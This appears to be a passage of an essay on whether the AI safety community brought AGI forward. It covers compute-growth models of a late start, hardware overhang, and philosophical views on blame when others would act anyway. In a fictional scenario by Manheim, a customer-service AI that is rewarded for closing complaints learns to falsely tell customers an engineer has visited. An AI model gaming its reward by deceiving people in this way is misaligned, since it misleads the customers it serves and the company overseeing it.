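A simple mathematical model shows what a late starter needs to catch up. Suppose AGI requires a fixed amount of training compute. The compute a developer can afford is its budget multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. Both grow exponentially, so their logarithms grow linearly and add up to the logarithm of the affordable compute.

Let *h* be the yearly growth from cheaper chips and *s* the yearly growth from bigger budgets, both on a logarithmic scale. At the rates Epoch AI measured, *h* = ln 1.37 ≈ 0.31 and *s* = ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25. Chips improve whether or not anyone is building AGI, but budgets start to grow only when serious work begins.

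If work starts on time and takes *T* years, the total growth is (*s* + *h*)*T*. Now suppose that it starts *D* years late, with the same first budget, and finishes *L* years late. Chips have had *T* + *L* years to improve, but budgets have had only *T* + *L* − *D* years to grow. The total has to be the same, so

*s*(*T* + *L* − *D*) + *h*(*T* + *L*) = (*s* + *h*)*T*,

which simplifies to

*L* = *D* × *s* / (*s* + *h*).

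With these rates, the fraction is 1.25 / 1.57, or about 0.80, so starting five years late means finishing 4.0 years late. Cheaper chips make up only one of the five years because they provide only about a fifth of the growth.

Better methods can shorten the delay further. If software keeps getting three times as efficient every year without the labs, ln 3 (about 1.10) is added to *h* in the denominator, and a five-year delay in starting delays the finish by about 2.3 years. In general, the fraction of the delay that remains equals the fraction of progress that can't happen until the work starts.

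| What improves during a five-year delay | Yearly growth in spending afterward | Delay at the finish |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 times | 5.0 years |
| Chips, at half the usual rate | 3.5 times | 4.5 years |
| Chips | 3.5 times | 4.0 years |
| Chips, and software at half the usual rate | 3.5 times | 3.4 years |
| Chips and software | 3.5 times | 2.3 years |
| Chips | 10 times | 0.4 years |

The rows without software listed leave it out of the calculation. If software is included but doesn't improve until the start, starting five years later with cheaper chips delays the finish by 4.4 years instead of 4.0.

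The last row assumes the original path would have taken ten years. Spending that grows 3.5-fold a year rises about 280,000-fold in that time. A late starter that raises spending tenfold every year reaches almost the same level in 5.4 years, so it finishes only about five months late.

The LessWrong reader's limit of 48 months is fairly demanding but not absurd. If chips and software both improved independently of the labs, starting ten years later would mean finishing 4.7 years later. If the original path took 20 years, spending after the later start would have to grow by a factor of 4.0 a year instead of 3.5 to reduce this to four years. If software progress had begun only with the labs, the finish would still be about 8.8 years later with spending growing at the usual rate. So the reader's claim depends much more on software than on chips. The same is true of the two-year delay that OpenAI's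 absence might have caused, which would shrink to 1.8 years at the finish if software progress began only with the labs and to 0.9 if it didn't.

### Would software have kept improving?

Assuming that software progress was entirely independent of the labs leads to strange results. Cheaper chips and better methods together cut the cost of reaching a given ability about fourfold a year, so five years would bring GPT-4's training run down from $40 million to about $40,000, which a university department could afford. But researchers achieved this rate of improvement when many people were training large models, and many of those researchers worked at the labs that the counterfactual is supposed to remove.

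Some of the progress clearly would have happened anyway. In 2017 Google published the transformer, whose advantage over older networks grows with compute. A developer that started late would therefore have got much of this advantage from its first large training run, even if nobody had noticed it in small ones.

Other methods could hardly have come before large models. Reasoning models learn from their own correct solutions, so the training works only on a language model that can already solve some of the problems. RLHF likewise gives disappointing results on a weak model, as OpenAI found when it tried the method on language in 2017. These methods are steps in the kind of chain the LessWrong reader doubted. A late starter could still have completed the steps faster than the original labs, since DeepSeek needed less than a year to get from its training algorithm to R1. For software, half the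 usual rate seems a more reasonable guess than the full rate, and it leaves 3.4 years of a five-year delay.

### Did AI pay for its own chips?

In the model, chips also improve regardless of demand from AI. But without that demand, Nvidia would have had less reason to add Tensor Cores, so a late starter would have found chips less suited to neural networks.

The number of chips matters as well as their price. Chipmakers expanded after ChatGPT because AI companies were ordering so many chips. If the boom had started five years later, nobody would have built most of those chips, so a late starter would not have had them to use. Critics of the overhang argument add that the boom has led companies to build power plants and to work out how to connect thousands of chips and keep them in use. A late starter would have had to do much of that itself.

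Halving the chip trend raises the delay at the finish only from 4.0 to 4.5 years, because chips were a small part of the growth. A chip shortage would be a bigger problem for the last row of the table, because nobody can raise spending tenfold a year for long if the factories can't fill the orders.

### Can spending jump?

That row is the strongest version of the defense, and the budgets make it seem plausible at first. A hundred times the cost of training GPT-3 would have been about $200 million, less than 1% of Alphabet's capital spending in 2019. In the model, a late starter saves about 1.5 years if its first budget is ten times the original, and 2.9 years if it is a hundred times the original. A five-year delay would then shrink to about one year at the finish, even if spending grew no faster afterward.

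But companies had the chance to make such a jump after GPT-3, and they didn't take it. Jones predicted in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months". Nine months later nobody had announced one, and Jones admitted that the post had been rather shrill. Even GPT-4, which OpenAI released almost three years after GPT-3, used only 68 times as much compute. Gwern's explanation was that GPT-3 had used up the overhang that an ordinary industrial research budget could cover, and that going much further took more money than managers would approve unless they believed in scaling.

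After ChatGPT, spending on AI chips grew about 2.7-fold a year between early 2023 and late 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute grew a little over fourfold a year over a similar period. If the largest investment boom in the field's history fell that far short of tenfold a year, a late starter probably couldn't have kept up that pace for five years. It could have made one or two big jumps early on, while the sums were still small for a company like Google, and then slowed down. The finish would then be delayed by more than a few months but well under four years.

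### Have other technologies caught up like this?

For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a researcher at AI Impacts also looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress. None was a good example of a pause with an outside cause followed by a rapid return to the old trend.

The land speed record came closest to catching up after a pause with a non-technical cause. It stopped rising in 1939 because of the war, and significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a car first broke it using a jet engine, which engineers had developed for aircraft in the meantime. The record then rose extremely fast for two years but stalled again just short of the earlier trend. Optical cables did catch up after a pause, but that pause had a technical cause, since the next design needed three improvements at once.

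AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and a pause dispels the excitement that attracts investors and students. A pause also slows improvement in the technology's main input if the technology accounted for much of the demand for it. AI accounts for a large share of the demand for GPUs, unlike racing cars, which account for almost none of the demand for jet engines.

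Only the last of these reasons clearly applies to a world without the AI safety community. Nobody would have banned large language models there, and investors would have had no failed boom to put them off. One reader replied to AI Impacts that most technologies are held back by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back by compute, which gets cheaper regardless of AI research. That distinction is fair, and it makes the missing precedents weaker evidence about AI. Still, anyone who expects AI to make up for a late start is predicting something that this search didn't find in any other technology.

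### An imagined history

David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, has written a story about how a later start might have gone. In it, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. AlexNet still wins its contest and Google still needs better translation, so the transformer still appears. But nobody talks about general intelligence or tries to build the largest possible model.

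In this scenario, language models arrive as a dull feature of cloud computing, and by 2025 they are answering customers' questions and writing procurement emails. Companies treat the models' failures as ordinary software faults. When a telephone company rewards its automated agent for closing complaints quickly, the agent learns to falsely tell customers that an engineer has already visited, and the company apologizes and carries on. Eventually Google, Microsoft and their Chinese competitors notice that bigger models work better and secretly start funding them. By early 2027 they are spending billions of dollars on models and have roughly caught up with AI development in our world, but hardly anyone has thought about how to control the models.

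Manheim says none of this is evidence. He offers it as a caution against the equally fictional assumption that AI would have come later without the safety-minded labs, and that people would have had more time to make it safe.

The story shows what a full catch-up requires. Its companies eventually train models as large as GPT-4 for a few million dollars instead of $100 million or more. If chips provide 37% more computing per dollar each year, four years of progress would cut $100 million only to about $28 million, so better methods have to provide the rest of the savings. The companies also need enough chips. In reality, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Manheim has ASML license its technology to several other companies during the pandemic, which lets chipmakers expand quickly when the boom comes. Without that luck, the late boom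 might have had to wait for factories.

### More safety work or less?

Even if a late start delayed AGI by several years, it would also shorten the period in which researchers can study systems like the ones they are worried about. Someone on LessWrong illustrated the choice with invented numbers, asking whether it would be better to have ten years to work on safety with the right kind of AI available only for the last two, or six years with it available throughout.

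In the model, a five-year delay gives researchers five more years before the start but less time between the start and the finish. If we leave software out, the finish moves back by 4.0 years, so they lose 1.0 year of work on real systems. The late start is then better for safety work only if a year with real systems is worth less than about 5 years without them. If software keeps improving without the labs, researchers lose 2.7 years and the threshold falls to about 1.9. If spending grows tenfold a year, they lose 4.6 years and it falls to about 1.1.

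Christiano's guess is well above all three. He thinks most of the safety community's work is at least ten times less valuable than work done close to the point of danger. He therefore believed that faster progress was probably good for safety until about GPT-3, and probably bad afterward. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he extended the argument to AI agents built on language models. He warned that if these agents are weak only because few people have invested in them, they are like "dry tinder", and progress will be sudden when investment comes.

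But the calculation treats every year after the start as equally useful, which overstates the value of the early ones. A safety researcher with access to AlexNet in 2012 could learn very little about controlling a modern language model. Christiano also thought that faster progress did harm by leaving the safety community less time to grow, and that this harm outweighed the benefit of avoiding an overhang. Fewer people were ready to work on the problem when useful experiments became possible.

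Yudkowsky's own side rejects the overhang argument more firmly. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of his book with Nate Soares, calls it "a pretty bad argument". Its supporters hoped that if the smartest AIs always needed a large part of the world's computers, their abilities would rise gradually and people could adapt. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that intelligence probably has thresholds. Humans evolved gradually from apes, but they can do vastly more. If AI is similar, using up the spare hardware early would not guarantee that its abilities rise gradually.

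Manheim and the LessWrong reader both argue that a later start would also have meant fewer people worrying about safety and less careful companies in the lead. Another participant in the 2023 thread would not have traded the whole history of LessWrong for five more years, because they thought that without it people would have put perhaps a hundredth as much direct effort into AI safety. These comparisons imagine a world without either the community's warnings or the labs, but the community's critics mostly object to the labs. Yudkowsky could have written everything he wrote about the dangers of AI without introducing Hassabis to Thiel, and people who already understood those dangers would then have had the extra years.

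## If it would have happened anyway, is anyone excused?

Suppose AI would have reached its present level on the same date without the AI safety community, as the defense claims. Then the community did not speed AI up. But people can do wrong without changing the outcome, as when several join in a harmful act that fewer could have carried out. Whether the labs' founders, funders and staff are excused depends on what we blame people for.

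### The weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, which later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). One of his examples is a scientist who is about to take a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research but says, correctly, that someone else will otherwise take the job. If that is a good excuse, it is hard to think of a wrong it wouldn't cover, since someone is always willing to work as a hired killer. Yet Glover, who judges acts by their consequences, thinks the excuse is very hard for people who do so to answer.

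Some people say only that their own part was too small to matter. Glover answers with a story in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later the bandits want to repeat the raid but have moral qualms. Each plate holds 100 beans, and nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, although no bandit has done any of them noticeable harm. Glover concludes that when a harm comes in degrees, each person's part counts as a fraction of the whole, not as zero.

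He treats elections differently, because a vote that doesn't change the winner has no effect on the result. The date when powerful AI arrives is more like the beans. Paul Christiano guessed that his early work brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. If 100 people each brought it forward by three days, and the effects simply add up, the total is about ten months. Each person's effect is small but real, unless somebody else would have brought the date forward by the same amount.

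Glover mostly accepts the excuse when somebody else really would have done the same thing. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for an ethics course, puts his view this way: an act that makes no difference isn't wrong. But Glover thinks people who use the excuse tend to overlook side effects. A scientist who takes a weapons job gives up the chance to do something useful, and the applicant who would otherwise have taken it may not do anything as useful instead. Colleagues may also start to think better of weapons research. A scientist who refuses on principle does a little to discredit that research, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite.

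These side effects apply to AI too. A safety-minded engineer who takes an ordinary job at a frontier lab may be easy to replace there, but perhaps nobody will do the safety work the engineer would have done elsewhere. Even if Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI had no effect on the pace of research, its endorsement could have affected how much officials trusted the company.

Glover admits that side effects don't always settle the matter. If the scientist has a large family to support, little influence and no other offers, taking the weapons job might be right.

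### When any two gifts would have been enough

Suppose a new lab needs $20 million to open. Three donors give $10 million each, and the lab brings AGI forward by two years. Any two gifts would have been enough, so each donor can truthfully say that the lab would have opened without their gift. If we add up the difference each donor made, we get zero. Yet if all three had refused, AGI would have come two years later.

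Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, shows that dividing responsibility equally, which here would assign each donor eight months of the two years, gives bad advice. In his example, a flood has trapped a hundred miners, and four people are ready to save them by standing on a platform, which is enough to raise the lift. A fifth person could join them, or could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. Equal division gives the fifth person credit for twenty lives for joining and only ten for going elsewhere, even though joining would save nobody extra and the ten others would die.

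Equal shares are just as misleading when nobody is replaceable. If rescuing a hundred people takes four volunteers and only four are available, each one's decision to join makes a difference of a hundred lives, not twenty-five. Similarly, if a lab can't open without its founders, its funder and its leading researcher, and none of them can be replaced, each makes the whole difference to whether it opens.

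Parfit measures the harm an act does by how much worse off it makes people. But that measure seems to excuse some murderers. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Given what the other does, neither makes him worse off, so neither would be acting wrongly, which Parfit calls absurd. His answer in 1984 was that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm. The people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. The group has to be the smallest because the victim would also have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, and Astaire had nothing to do with the shooting.

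Any two of the three donors could have stopped the lab by refusing, so there are three smallest groups that could have stopped it, and each donor belongs to two. Parfit noticed the same problem with five rescuers on a platform that needs four. He thought that in such cases we have to ask what people knew or had reason to believe when they acted.

Suppose one donor must decide before hearing from the other two, and thinks each of them will independently give with probability *q*. This donor's gift is decisive only if exactly one of the others gives, which has probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). The expected speed-up from the gift is that probability times 24 months.

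| Chance that each other donor gives | Chance that this gift is decisive | Expected speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12 months |
| 80% | 32% | 7.7 months |
| 95% | 9.5% | 2.3 months |
| 100% | 0% | none |

Once all three have given, the donor can truthfully say in every row that the gift made no difference. But in the second row the donor took a nearly one-in-three chance of bringing AGI forward by two years. A consequentialist who judges decisions by their expected effects can criticize that donor without saying anything about what the three did together.

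Parfit later preferred this kind of explanation. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he withdrew his claim that we sometimes need to appeal to the effects of what a group does. He argued that blame should depend on what people had reason to believe when they acted. If neither gunman knew about the other, each tried to commit murder and is to blame for that. If they had agreed to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because neither would have fired without the other's promise. If they had not agreed but each was certain that the other would shoot, we have to ask why they shot.

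The point about agreements matters in a close-knit community. If three donors each give only because the other two have promised to, their promises make a difference even though no single payment does. Richard Ngo argues that the most likely replacements for OpenAI's staff came from the same community. If so, "someone else would have done it" might excuse one researcher but not the community as a whole.

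Here, though, we grant that outsiders would have done it. On Parfit's 1984 view, the smallest group who could have kept AI from arriving so soon would then include both people in the community and people at companies such as Google and Meta. The community's members would still share responsibility with those outsiders.

### Taking part

Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher, goes further in *Complicity* (2000). He argues that people who intentionally take part in a group's harmful project are accountable for what the group does. According to Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), this holds "independently of the actual difference I make". One of Kutz's examples is an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe the company also uses them in land mines. Another is Miriam, a pacifist whose university laboratory has military funding for work that will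 probably lead to weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

A researcher at a frontier lab who says "I only work on alignment" is in a similar position to Miriam, although the researcher may be trying to make the lab's models less dangerous, while Miriam's research helps the military make weapons. But alignment research can also help a lab sell its models, as RLHF did, so the researcher can't always separate safety work from commercial work.

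Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on what goes on in people's minds, since some people are very good at deceiving themselves. Pauer-Studer proposes asking instead whether a person's description of the job fits the organization's aims and rules. Suppose an employee says the job is to keep dangerous models from being built too soon, but the company has to keep building stronger models to attract investors. The description doesn't fit the company, even if it is sincere.

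Kutz's principle doesn't completely answer the defense. It removes the need for each individual to make a difference, but the group must still do some harm or wrong together. If rivals would have released the same models on the same day, a lab as a whole did no harm by speeding up AI, if harm is measured by the difference made. Its conduct can still count as harmful under the NESS test, which asks whether an act was a necessary part of a sufficient set of conditions.

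Other philosophers doubt that we can separate complicity from causation. John Gardner, in *Complicity and causality*, argues that nobody is complicit in a wrong without making some difference to it. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, thinks a causal connection to the harm is what matters in cases like the two gunmen, even though neither shot makes the harm worse. On that reading, taking part isn't enough to make someone guilty, but a person who helped cause the harm isn't cleared just because someone else would have caused it anyway.

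On what Parfit calls the Kantian view, blame depends only on what people intended and tried to do. Most of the people whom critics accuse of speeding up AI wanted to prevent a catastrophe, so they bear fairly little blame on this view, whether or not others would have done the same in their place. Anyone who expected to make AI more dangerous and went ahead for money or prestige is more to blame on this view, even if AI happens to turn out well, because blame can't depend on luck. Parfit accepted the view only conditionally, since he doubted that anyone deserves anything.

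Some people would refuse the weapons job even if refusing changed nothing. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may enter the world, but not through him. Glover admires people who live this way but rejects the principle, because others may suffer when they refuse. He discusses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. A visitor who refuses avoids killing anyone, but nineteen more people die. A researcher who could make a frontier lab's models much safer, but stays away only to avoid taking part, faces a milder form of the same objection.

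### From excuse to license

People also use inevitability to justify things they haven't done yet, arguing that they may go ahead because others will act if they don't. Someone who is still deciding can influence what the others do, so this argument needs stronger evidence than the excuse that a past act did no harm because others would have done the same.

Glover describes spirals, in which each person's choice makes others more likely to choose the same way. A small party that loses votes starts to look hopeless and then loses more. Something similar can happen in a technology race. Elon Musk helped start OpenAI partly in reaction to DeepMind, and OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a rumor about Anthropic. Each newcomer who joins because the race seems inevitable makes it harder for the others to stop.

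Parfit's 1988 draft also argues that people who are almost sure the others will go ahead should still hold back, if doing so does no harm and there is even a slight chance that enough others will hold back too. Defenders of the more careful labs say that holding back would do harm, because a less careful company would take the lead. If they are right, a lab that stops alone could make things worse, and the labs would have to find a way to stop together.

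*The Moral Problem of Worse Actors* discusses people who consider doing something they would normally have reason to avoid, because someone worse will do it if they don't. It takes the problem seriously, but warns that many bad actors could use the same argument to justify their actions. Its proposed safeguards include appeals to integrity and a responsibility to compensate.

Parfit gives a case in which the fact that a harm would happen anyway can help justify causing it. Someone has tricked a man into drinking poison, and he will die painfully within minutes. Parfit says a bystander should save another person's life even if doing so also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Founders who say they are joining an unavoidable race to make it safer are making the same kind of argument. But the bystander knows that the man has drunk the poison and that the other person will live.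 In 2015 Sam Altman could say that Google was ahead in AI, but nobody had yet committed to training giant language models, and nobody knew whether OpenAI would make the race any safer.

The clearest recent use of inevitability as a license to speed up AI comes from Mechanize, whose founders argue that technology follows a largely fixed path. Barnett and colleagues end their essay on inevitability by asking, "Want to help accelerate the inevitable?" and saying that the company is hiring software engineers. But if new engineers can accelerate the automation of work, then its date isn't fixed, and inevitability can't excuse the engineers for their part in bringing it forward.

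Barnett and colleagues also argue that full automation would be good. They expect it to bring great wealth and medical cures that could lengthen billions of lives, so they want it sooner. If they are right about the benefits, that argument could justify the invitation whether or not automation was inevitable. It is of little use to people in the AI safety community who believed that earlier automation would be more dangerous.

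Drago objects that the belief in inevitability leaves people "blameless" for their choices, and that Mechanize needs engineers to believe it so that they will join. Drago compares the company to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to bring it about, and to John Calvin, who preached although he thought God had already decided whom to save. The comparison with Marx isn't quite fair as a charge of inconsistency, because someone can believe that a revolution is certain and still want it to come sooner. But anyone who wants credit for hastening it must also accept the blame if that turns out badly.

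### Do safety researchers discount the credit too?

A defender who says that others would have built the same AI should also ask whether others would have done the same safety research. Parfit applies his rule to benefits as well as harms, so the fifth rescuer gets no credit for the miners whom four others would have saved. If safety researchers are excused for advancing AI because others would have made the same advance, they also deserve no credit for safety advances that others would have made.

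The discount on blame for advancing AI capabilities needn't equal the discount on credit for safety work. Suppose five other groups each have a 30% chance a year of making a particular capabilities advance, while only one other group might produce a particular safety result, with a 10% chance a year. The expected wait is about 1.2 years for the capabilities advance and 10 years for the safety result, so a person who had done both would have brought the safety result forward by much more. Defenders who think there would have been far less safety work without LessWrong believe something like this.

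Safety researchers were plausibly hard to replace, largely because so few people took AGI seriously. The same shortage made it harder to replace the people who founded and funded laboratories to build AGI. A defender who cites the shortage to claim credit for safety research has to explain why it didn't also matter when DeepMind and OpenAI were looking for money and staff.

Applying different discounts to a single technique is harder still. If somebody else would have developed RLHF a year later, its benefits to safety research and to commercial products would both have come later. Christiano's position is consistent only because he thought safety researchers could use RLHF long before companies needed it.

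### What did people say at the time?

Oliver Habryka complained that after ChatGPT some RLHF researchers stopped saying their work might not happen without them and began calling it inevitable. He acknowledged that he might be misremembering some of what Christiano had told him.

Even if his memory is right, the later claim could be true. Researchers can learn that an idea they thought was neglected had more supporters than they realized. But on Parfit's 1988 view, what they learn later doesn't change how much blame they deserve for the original decision. They are like the gunman who learns only afterward that someone else was shooting too. If they expected their work to make a difference, we should judge them by the difference they had reason to expect, including any faster progress toward commercial AI.

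Altman does better on this test, because he told Musk before they founded OpenAI that AI was probably coming anyway. He didn't invent the argument afterward to escape blame. But the prediction could still have been wrong, and someone who acts on a prediction should have good evidence for it.

### Blame and lessons

Parfit's 1988 draft includes another mining accident that shows how a good decision can look wrong afterward. Floodwater is rising, and ten trapped miners are all in one of two shafts, with each shaft equally likely. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in one shaft and none if they are in the other. Closing the second gate does the reverse. Closing the third gate saves nine wherever they are. The rescuers should close the third gate, since either of the others would save only five on average. Once they find the men, they will know that a different gate would have saved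 one more. Nobody should blame them, and they should make the same choice next time if they have the same information.

When Eliezer Yudkowsky helped DeepMind's founders reach Peter Thiel, he had little reason to expect that the company's success would lead Elon Musk to help start a rival. The introduction may have been reasonable given what he knew. But people now know that one ambitious lab can provoke another, so even if Yudkowsky deserves no blame, that doesn't by itself excuse someone who makes a similar introduction today.

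Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI is easier to criticize. A foundation worried about advanced AI could have foreseen that funding a leading lab might speed up AI development, but Open Philanthropy's published explanation of the grant didn't discuss this. Its staff may have considered the risk privately and judged it small. If they didn't consider it, that was a mistake whether or not the grant had any effect.

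People can also learn from a choice that did no harm. The donor in the second row of the table had a 32% chance of bringing AGI forward by two years, and the gift made no difference only because both other donors also gave. If a donor makes five such gifts to different labs, each with an independent 32% chance of being decisive, there is an 85% chance (1 − 0.68⁵) that at least one will be.
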